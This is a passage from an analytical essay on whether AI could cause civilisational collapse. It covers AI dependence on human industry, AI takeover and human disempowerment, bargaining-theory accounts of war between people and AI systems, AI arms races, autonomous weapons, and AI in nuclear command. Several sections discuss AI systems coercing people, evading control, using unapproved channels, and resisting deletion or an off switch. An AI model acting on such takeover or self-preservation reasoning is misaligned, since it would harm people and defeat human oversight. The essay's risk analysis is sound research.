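A study confined to present-day weapons might find little risk because it leaves out future inventions. A study of known weapons in 1935 would have left out nuclear bombs, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until December 1938. Less than seven years later, a nuclear bomb destroyed Hiroshima. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists properties that a model must have before we can use it to evaluate the argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. A study that leaves out future inventions might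 not test that argument, because the argument is about those inventions.

An objection that relies on unknown weapons is hard to test, as one commenter on the post pointed out when asking for a concrete example. It also weakens RAND's list of methods more than its list of requirements. The atomic bomb was a new idea in 1939, but building it still took the factories, uranium and workforce of the Manhattan Project. A weapon that an AI invented would presumably also need materials, energy and a way of reaching its targets. Anyone who thinks an AI could avoid the remaining requirements by being very intelligent has to explain how, including where it would get a factory.

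The Observatory's other objection is stronger. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which a country of 9 million people surrendered:

1,150 deaths ÷ 9,000,000 inhabitants ≈ 0.01%

An AI system that gained control of people in this way could kill them later by any method and at any speed. But the calculation leaves out most of what made the Dutch surrender possible. A German army had been fighting its way across the Netherlands for five days and was ready to occupy it. The bombing persuaded the Dutch commanders that resistance was hopeless because German troops were there to exploit it. The occupiers then governed largely through the existing Dutch civil service. So the example is good evidence that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does, but not that a system with no army could do it.

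### Dependence on human industry

RAND's fourth requirement is the basis of a separate argument that AI is unlikely to wipe people out. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They think none of these applies to AI at present, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. They expect a superintelligent system to understand this dependence and protect humanity, much as we have reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen.

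They accept that the argument would fail in a fully automated economy, in which machines did the mining, shipping, building and repairs. But creating such an economy would take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* makes the case in more detail. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) Much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI might learn to do this work, but it could not be confident of succeeding until it had tried, so killing everyone before then would be reckless. The post puts the working life of chips at five to seven years, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according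 to Bengio and colleagues. An AI that killed everyone and started building a factory the same day would therefore have at most four years to spare, and perhaps none, even if it could build as quickly as people do. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, because much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks of losing its operators.

AI systems may not always depend on human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that makes its own robots, power plants and chips, and so keeps growing without human workers. At first, AI systems would design the robots and manage the people who built them. The financial rewards for automating manual work would be enormous, which is a reason to doubt that companies would stop at Richards and colleagues' checkpoints. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that dependence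 will decline in stages, and describes a scenario in which machines eventually build an industry in space over decades or a century. That would protect them from human interference without a fight on Earth, so independence would not necessarily give them a reason to attack.

People disagree widely about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could repair themselves, run their power plants and go on expanding after a plague killed everyone. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), she called this plausible within five to ten years. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, her opponent, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, thinks it could take 50 years or longer. He points to the slow progress of robots and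 self-driving cars. Past progress supports Lee's view more than Cotra's, but people designed those machines, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI speeding up the design.

Another problem is that the argument assumes good judgement. Newfoundland's fishing industry depended on cod, and no crew wanted to lose the fishery, but local and foreign fleets caught so many cod that the Canadian government closed the main fishery in 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. Several AI systems competing for resources might damage the human economy in the same way, even if each of them needed it.

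An AI system's dependence on human workers also protects people less than Richards and colleagues suggest. A system that needed miners and engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to keep them free, and it might not need the billions of other people. Dependence also would not deter a system that had made a mistake or whose goals did not require its own survival. For example, a program whose only goal was to win a war by Friday would have no reason to avoid actions that would make the power grid fail on Saturday.

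The argument therefore counts most against deliberate extinction by a system that aims to keep running, and least against collapse caused by error. The need for electricity still gives people some control over present systems. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest AI training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts on current trends, enough for millions of American homes. Nobody can hide that much demand for long, and whoever controls the supply can cut it off.

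### How much power people would have to lose

An AI system might also defeat people without killing most of them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) assumes that AI systems will seek and get a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He argues that the answer is not obvious because "power" is ambiguous. *Power-to* is the ability to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains it without taking it from anyone, and may give it to others. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If an AI gains illegitimate power over people, they necessarily lose some power. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power as a means to their goals concerns power-to, so it does not by itself show that people would lose power.

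Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power. *Domination* means AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer get the things they need, such as food and shelter, to build decent lives. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. People might be disenfranchised and still live well. In one of his examples, they keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy.

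The amount of power an AI would need depends on which of these is at stake. Bales thinks AI systems could plausibly dominate people, in the sense of being able to coerce them, once they were capable and numerous enough and people had given them control of crucial military and economic systems. It is less clear whether they would use that ability. A weak system could not overpower anyone, while an extremely strong one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance. A system would have the most reason to coerce people if its power fell between these extremes, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", but he is not sure that such a zone exists.

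Force may also be a poor strategy. People would fight back, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with some AI systems against others. An AI that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it. Bales suggests that if people could still retaliate with sufficiently destructive weapons, AI systems might leave them enough resources to flourish.

Large-scale incapacitation is the closest of the three to collapse. It does not require a Goldilocks zone, because a system could take the resources people need even if its goals had nothing to do with what people did. But it would probably require a system with a nearly limitless goal, such as making as much money as possible forever, and enough power to seize almost everything. A system with a modest goal would seek only modest resources, although a very large number of such systems might use up what people need.

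Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, including that AI systems will have far-reaching goals, that they will outnumber people and that force will work better for them than trade. He doesn't think the case needs all ten to be true, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative. His analysis also separates losing control from losing civilisation. An AI system that took over the economy to use it would have a reason to keep it running. A war over who was in charge might do more damage than a victory by either side.

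### States, small groups and AI systems

The table compares what a state, a small group and an AI system could bring to an attempt to collapse civilisation. "Shown" means it has happened, in the world or in a test. "Plausible" means it would extend something that has happened. "Speculative" means it depends on technology, access or motives for which there is no good evidence yet.

| | State | Small human group | AI system |
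|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shown for mass killing; speculative for ending civilisation | Shown. A few sects have wanted an apocalypse. | Shown when a person supplies the goal; speculative as a goal of its own |
| Labour | Shown. States have mobilised millions of people. | Shown, but only up to some thousands | Shown for work on computers; plausible through hired or deceived people; speculative through robots |
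| Weapons access | Shown. Nine states have nuclear weapons. | Plausible for biological weapons as costs fall; speculative for nuclear arsenals | Shown for breaking into computer networks; speculative for weapons of mass destruction |
| Coordination | Shown, though people may refuse orders | Shown on a small scale | Shown among hundreds of agents in software; speculative across a whole industry |
| Speed | Shown. Arsenals take decades to build and minutes to launch. | Shown. Serious plots have taken years. | Shown in software; speculative in building factories or weapons |
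| Concealment | Shown, for years at a time | Shown for small plots; speculative for large ones | Plausible. Agents have used channels nobody approved, but investigators later found them. |
| Managing without others | Plausible for large states with their own food, fuel and arms | Plausible for survival; speculative for keeping up modern technology | Speculative. People keep its power stations and chip factories running. |

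The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and thousands of followers, and its leader predicted an apocalypse that he wanted to help bring about. Its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Purpose and money were not enough because the sect lacked technical skill. AI might supply some of that skill to a similar group, but it would then be an instrument rather than an agent.

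Nearly everything that AI systems have shown they can do, as listed in the last column, concerns software. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence of coordination, but it also shows how much the agents still lacked. They did not make or move anything physical, and they ran throughout on machines that OpenAI could switch off. The supply of chips also limits how many copies an AI can make of itself. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company holds between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time, so an escaped system would have to steal or rent capacity that was already in use.

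AI systems may have an advantage over human organisations because they may be less likely to refuse to take part. Mass killing has always depended on people who might refuse, though too few did. Copies of a single AI system could all have the same goal, so if one was willing to help, the others probably would be too. This similarity could also be a weakness, since a fault or safeguard that stopped one copy might stop them all.

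Unlike an AI system, a state already has weapons, factories and people who know how to run them, but it acts more slowly and its members can object. If an AI system aimed to cause collapse, building that capacity itself would be the slowest and most visible option. Influencing a government that already had it would take far less effort.

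## How AI could lead to a major war

States often have conflicting interests, but nearly all of these conflicts end without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years and never fought each other directly. Conflicting goals alone therefore cannot explain a war, whether between two states or, at some future date, between people and AI systems.

### The bargaining theory of war

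James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly for both sides, so they would do better to agree in advance on something close to the expected result. To explain a war, one therefore has to identify what prevented such a deal. Showing that each side expected to gain by fighting is not enough, because a settlement might have given both more.

Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole territory, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself.

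A's expected result from war = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

B's expected result from war = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.3, which means that A gets less than 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. If p is A's chance of winning and c is the cost to each state, the range is:

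p − c(A) < A's share < p + c(B)

A range of deals that both sides would prefer to war exists whenever war would destroy lives or resources, provided that leaders do not seek risk for its own sake and can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, since states can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) argues that wars over supposedly indivisible things happen because states do not trust each other to keep to a deal.

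Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that each side knows things the other does not. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 0.7, A will demand at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, which adds up to more than 1. They could compare their evidence, but a weak state has a reason to bluff, and a strong one may lose an advantage by revealing its strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, perhaps partly because Japan had kept the army's strength secret.

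The other reason is that a state may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose A and B agree about the odds, but both know that B is growing stronger and that A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 by next year. A settlement next year would give A between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas war now gives it 0.5. B would like to prevent that war by promising A a permanent share of 0.6, which would be better for both. But next year B could expect 0.7 from fighting, so it would have a strong reason to demand more than the agreed 0.4. The promise prevents war only if A believes it, and no court can force B to keep it.

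Paying A in advance might not be enough either. If the coming year accounts for a tenth of the territory's total value, and B gives up the whole territory for that year, A can still expect at most:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

In this example, A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon applies this to Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. He doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war.

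### War between people and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to future AI systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can plan around other people's decisions, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. This middle range of power resembles Bales's "Goldilocks zone", since much weaker systems would pose little threat and vastly stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

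Goldstein thinks such systems could fight without a government. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool their money to pay for mutual protection. They might also fight as rebels in a civil war, most likely in a country with weak institutions. No existing AI system has nearly this much power or independence, so the argument is hypothetical.

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a war. There would be no earlier war between them to learn from, test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, and a biological weapon that killed people might do nothing to a computer. He accepts that uncertainty alone would not cause a war, because both sides could agree that the odds were unclear. But they might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People might also assume that AI systems would always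 obey, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%.

A more serious problem is that neither side could trust the other's promises. AI systems keep improving, so people would have a reason to attack before the systems became too powerful to defeat. AI systems that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. In later work that Goldstein cites, Fearon argued that rational opponents can often adjust a settlement as power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps in ability would be the most dangerous. Some disputes would also be about power itself, and even a compromise would change the balance between the two sides. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who agreed to let it improve itself.

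Once a war had begun, the two sides might find it hard to limit. Goldstein assigns each side a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back if it expects the other to, but not otherwise. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states form such expectations around obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Such lines might be harder to find in a war with AI systems, which might have no territory or civilians of their own and whose data centres might be in human cities.

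Fearon is less worried about these situations. He thinks two states would easily solve them by talking, because neither gains by cheating if it trusts the other to hold back. People and AI systems could also talk. Goldstein suggests publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. The lack of dividing lines may therefore matter less than the problem of making credible promises, which talking does not solve.

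In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Goldstein proposed that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They argued that this would make humans safer, whether or not AI systems deserve rights. A system that owns nothing and that people can switch off at any time has little to lose from a conflict, whereas one that earns money by trading with people would lose its future income. Many small trades would also let each side learn whether the other keeps its word.

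However, trade does not reliably prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Property would make AI systems more powerful, which could speed up the shift that gives people a reason to attack. The systems would also have to trust that a later government would not take their rights away. The proposal looks most promising while people and AI systems still need each other.

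Some philosophers doubt that conflicting goals would lead to destruction. Rory Svarc points out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with the general point but reply that deterrence keeps states in check, and that it requires opponents of roughly comparable power. They add that people might treat AI systems badly, constantly deleting and replacing them, which would give the systems more reason to fight.

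Suppose, in the bargaining theory, that an AI system has a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of only 0.1% of the world's resources by fighting. It can expect 98.9% from war, so it would reject any settlement that left people more than 1.1%. Svarc is right that some deal would still be better than war for both sides, but about 1% of the world's resources might not be enough to feed and supply its present population, so civilisation could collapse without a war. People would do better if the system also cared somewhat about their welfare, as Svarc thinks it might.

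### Preventive war over an AI lead

States could fight a war over AI with weapons they already have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers what might happen if the United States or China came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Some strategists believe that AGI would soon lead to far more capable AI, and that whoever controlled it could dominate the world. A rival that believed this would expect to lose much of its power, and could not rely on the leading state's promise of restraint.

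Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this looks less likely now that an American president has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Cyberattacks might not stop the other side's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that it could present as harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if the other side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, since China claims the island, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

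It is also unclear how much a state would gain from an AI lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), by two of the same authors, illustrates this with hypothetical levels of AI progress. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Large leads may be hard to build because catching up is usually easier than moving ahead. Rivals can also steal models. On a common five-level security scale, leading companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-equipped governments. Even a state with much better AI might need a long time to turn it into large numbers of weapons.

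These doubts weaken the case for preventive war only if leaders share them. A government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent control would have the same reason to attack whether or not it was right.

Weak security could even ease tensions, because a state that can steal its rival's models has less to fear from falling behind. In Fearon's theory, a rising state can sometimes gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this makes an attack on it less likely. A state that leads in AI might therefore benefit from sharing some of its advances or accepting limits that others could verify. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing safety research first, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing, and that an American attempt to win could start a race.

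### Second-strike capability and time to decide

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines and mobile launchers provide much of this capability because they are hard to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could make them easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could attack launchers and command centres very quickly. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might help to build a missile defence that could stop the missiles that survived such an attack.

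Fearon's theory shows why such changes would be dangerous. Let p(first) be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p(second) its chance if B does. No settlement is safe from a surprise attack if:

p(first) − p(second) > c(A) + c(B)

If each side's losses from war equal 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute, no settlement can satisfy both sides when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.2. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A would attack unless a settlement gave it at least 0.65 of the disputed value, and B would attack unless A accepted at most 0.55. The threat of nuclear retaliation normally prevents such attacks by making the losses enormous. A state that could destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike would improve its chance of winning and also avoid most of those losses.

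A first strike meant to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy would have to be almost perfect. If a state destroyed 95% of an enemy's 200 launchers, ten would remain, and each might destroy a city. Nobody could test the plan in advance. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligent system. They also note that AI might make nuclear forces easier to protect. In a 1995 article, Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overestimated that advantage, they did not treat it as a sufficient reason to attack. The advantage matters more because it leaves less room for a settlement when something else goes wrong.

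Even if mistaken, a state's fear of losing its nuclear weapons could lead it to fire them early, as in GovAI's example, or to treat ambiguous signals as an attack.

Faster weapons would also leave less time to think. In October 1962 President Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike on Cuba, but after almost a week of debate with his advisers he announced a blockade instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a faster crisis might leave no time even for a hotline call. Secret cyberattacks could increase the danger. If one country had already disabled some of another's weapons without the other knowing, both might expect to win. These dangers exist even if no government puts AI inside its nuclear command systems.

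### Would AI make leaders more rational?

AI might also prevent some wars. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could be less prone than leaders to emotion and errors of judgement in a crisis, and that it could help states check compliance with arms agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that designers could train systems to be especially reliable. Wishful thinking about victory has contributed to many wars, so better advice would help if leaders listened to it.

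But the advice might not be better. AI systems learn partly from human writing and may pick up human biases. An enemy might manipulate them, and officials under pressure might trust them too much. According to Rendall and colleagues, the strategist Kenneth Payne thinks that people can use empathy to work out what an enemy means, so an AI programmed to expect purely rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the officials avoided.

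A deeper problem is that Fearon's theory already assumes rational leaders. In the example of the declining state, A correctly calculates that war gives it 0.5 and peace at most 0.3, and it attacks because it cannot rely on B's promise. Better reasoning would help prevent wars caused by misjudgement, but it might make a war like this one more likely by letting A see its decline sooner. To prevent such a war, AI would have to make promises more believable. Monitoring could help, and Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let states make binding commitments, but nobody has built a system that could make a great power keep its promises.

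### Aggression without soldiers' cooperation

AI could become an opponent or change the calculations of states, but people could also use it directly to attack others. Some of AI's defenders, including Huemer, think human misuse is the greater danger. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, so an aggressor could use it to kill without relying on soldiers, who might refuse.

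Leaders would still need people to build, transport, load and repair the weapons. But they might need fewer people, who would be further from the victims, and many of whom might not know what the weapons were for. Engineers can also refuse to take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract expire, but other companies continued the work. A language model might also refuse an order to kill if its developers had trained it to, but a government could train its own model.

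Replacing soldiers with robots could also make wars easier to start. In the first example, each side lost 0.1 by fighting, and A's share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If robots cut that loss to 0.02 for each side, the range would shrink to 0.58–0.62. The two sides could then fail to settle if their estimates of A's chance differed by more than four percentage points, compared with 20 before. This effect would be much weaker between nuclear powers, which could still destroy each other's cities.

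Autonomous weapons alone probably could not destroy civilisation. Ukraine, one of the world's largest producers of military drones, made more than two million in 2024. Even if each had killed one person, which is far more than drones achieve, the death toll would have been much smaller than that of the Second World War. A larger industrial power could make many more, and drones could attack power stations and food supplies as well as people. But a state trying to cause collapse this way would need an enormous industry and would have to keep it running while other states fought back.

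### AI in recent wars

Some armies already use AI to find or attack targets. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the United Nations that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that they had killed anyone in this way, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

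In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had been used to choose targets in Gaza. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers also said that human commanders set the limit on civilian deaths and had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant.

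Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and people fly most of them. Some drones use AI to follow a target over the last few hundred metres, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, that this could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Soldiers operated the machines from a distance, so the attack put them in less danger but still needed their cooperation.

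The United States used AI in its war with Iran in 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, said that AI tools were helping them sort large amounts of data in seconds, and that people still made the final decisions about what to shoot. His statement does not show how much AI changed the number of strikes or deaths.

In all of these wars, people chose to fight and AI helped them use conventional weapons. None caused harm close to the collapse of civilisation, and the use of AI is a poor guide to how deadly a recent war has been. By some estimates, as many as 600,000 people died in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022. AI played no known part in most of those deaths, and many of the victims died of hunger or lack of medical care while the region was under blockade.

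## Algorithms in nuclear command, control and communications

AI could also help to cause an unplanned nuclear war by leading a government to believe a false warning of attack. States watch for nuclear attacks and control their own weapons through *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), a network of sensors, communication links, procedures and people. A faulty algorithm in this network could trigger such a war.

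American officials sum up the purpose of NC3 as "always/never": the weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and never otherwise. The two aims conflict, because a quicker procedure for sending a valid order leaves less time to notice a mistaken one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American network has 250 separate systems by some estimates, and the military is replacing many of them. The Congressional Research Service also cites a forecast that maintaining and modernising the network will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Much of the current equipment is too old to run modern AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists. Planners therefore have some time to decide where to allow AI.

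### From detection to launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives a total warning time of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines. The US government does not publish how it would divide that time. The best-known estimates for each step are approximate and come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command.

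*Detection* takes about a minute. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland pick up the missiles some minutes later, once they have risen above the horizon. Software has filtered these signals from the start, and not always well. In October 1960 the new radar in Greenland reported the rising Moon as a missile attack. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems use rule-based AI, with rules written in advance by people, to identify launches and calculate missile paths. Human operators then check the result. Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples, seems to be at an earlier stage. According to Hays, developers are exploring it to combine data from different sensors and reject false signals such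 as space debris or reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has tried out algorithms that tell missile paths apart.

For the *assessment*, duty officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, have about three minutes to say how confident they are that the attack is real. American guidance calls for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. This is harder for an attack from the south, because the United States has closed its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. A system called Pathfinder already merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for NORAD's operators. Engineers are also adding many small, cheaper satellites, and Hays asks how much weight officers should give to their lower-quality data.

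If the warning still looks credible, officers hold a series of *conferences* over secure lines. In the first, they examine the data. The President and senior commanders then join a missile attack conference, where Blair thought the briefing on the options might last as little as 30 seconds. AI for this stage is mostly planned or proposed. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, says it is developing human-led, AI-enabled decision-support tools. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, has described tools that would quickly model possible missions. Hays suggests software that would run war games during a crisis to predict how an enemy would react to each American move. Mishra and Reiner write that expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, have already sped up decisions in nuclear command, but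 they give no example.

The President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Blair estimated that in the worst cases the President would have about six minutes to decide, and Ronald Reagan gave the same figure in his memoirs. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans, which planners can adapt during a crisis. The specialists at the federation's workshop considered planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI, because there is little real data to test it on and little time for people to check its output. They did not know whether the United States was considering generative AI for any part of NC3.

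The President can wait until incoming missiles land before deciding whether to retaliate, because submarines could still strike back later. The pressure to decide sooner comes mainly from the 400 American missiles in fixed silos, which an attack might destroy. Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack.

*Authentication* takes perhaps a minute. The President reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and an officer at the Pentagon checks it. Both Hays and the federation's workshop discuss AI that might help verify identities and signals, but neither names a system in use for this purpose. Authentication shows only that the order came from the President, and the code would be correct even if the President had believed a false alarm.

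In the last step, *transmission*, the Pentagon sends a short encrypted message by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Two people must act together to carry out the order, and electronic locks on most of the weapons require a code. Blair estimates that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the President's order, and submarine missiles could follow about ten minutes later. Hays sees little danger in AI that predicts when an antenna will need repair. He worries more about a proposal to let AI reroute messages around jamming or damage, because the new route might bypass someone who was supposed to take part in the decision.

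Researchers disagree about how much AI is already in the network, partly because they define AI differently. The federation's workshop concluded that the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programmed rules, to combine early-warning data. However, a background paper for the same workshop says that "AI" usually refers to machine learning in discussions of NC3. On that narrower definition, there is little public evidence of AI in the steps between warning and launch.

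### Russia, China and shorter distances

Russia's president also has a briefcase, as do the defence minister and chief of the general staff. Published Russian policy allows the president to order a launch if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian territory. American land-based missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, but a submarine in the Norwegian Sea could hit Moscow in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes, leaving very little time for a decision. Russia rebuilt its network of warning radars after the Soviet Union collapsed but has only a few working warning satellites, so it may have trouble confirming a launch by two independent methods. It has published almost nothing about its use of AI in these systems.

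China may be moving towards launching on warning too. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. If China still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, only part of its force could respond that quickly. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds, and a command centre can receive the warning within three or four minutes. Su and colleagues found no public evidence directly linking AI to efforts to build the warning systems needed for launching on warning, although several nuclear-armed states have explored the idea.

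Neighbouring nuclear states have even less time to respond. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired supersonic cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI. The short warning could equally be a reason not to make any irreversible decision in that time, since neither people nor AI can tell much about a warhead from the missile's flight.

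### Links with conventional command

AI might also enter nuclear command from the conventional forces, which are adopting it much faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The Pentagon wants to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its forces in a similar way. It called this plan Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) and later added "Combined" to the name because allies are to join.

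The plan is mainly for conventional war, and the Air Force's part of it has no formal role in nuclear operations. But the two networks share satellites, radars and communications. In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second most senior American military officer, said that NC3 would operate partly within JADC2. The same algorithm could therefore sort data for an officer looking for a tank and for one looking for a nuclear missile. Participants in the federation's workshop worried that AI might gradually spread this way into nuclear uses that nobody had designed or tested it for.

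When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, a government can also misread the purpose of an attack on that equipment. A group of American satellites built to carry nuclear orders mostly carries ordinary military messages. Suppose that China disabled some of them in a war over Taiwan to disrupt American ships and aircraft. Officers in Washington could not be sure that this was its only aim, because China would also want to destroy those satellites before a nuclear attack. The physicist James Acton described this danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Algorithms that found and attacked communications targets faster might worsen this danger by leaving commanders less time to notice which targets also served nuclear forces.

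To be certified for nuclear use, a system must pass a strict process intended to show that it will work exactly as designed, even during an attack. Conventional systems do not need this certification, and Hays warns that the military is deploying sensor networks that may contribute to nuclear warning before anyone has settled how to certify them. Frequent software updates make certification harder, because each update may change how the system behaves.

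### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber force's headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Data simulating an attack for training had got into the live warning system. Fighter jets took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without the President. Officers held a threat assessment conference and asked the crews operating the satellites and radars whether they had detected a launch. None had, and the alarm ended after about six minutes without escalating to a missile attack conference.

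The next alarm came in the early hours of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to the other command posts, to confirm that the lines were working. A faulty chip that cost less than a dollar replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed nothing. The fault returned three days later.

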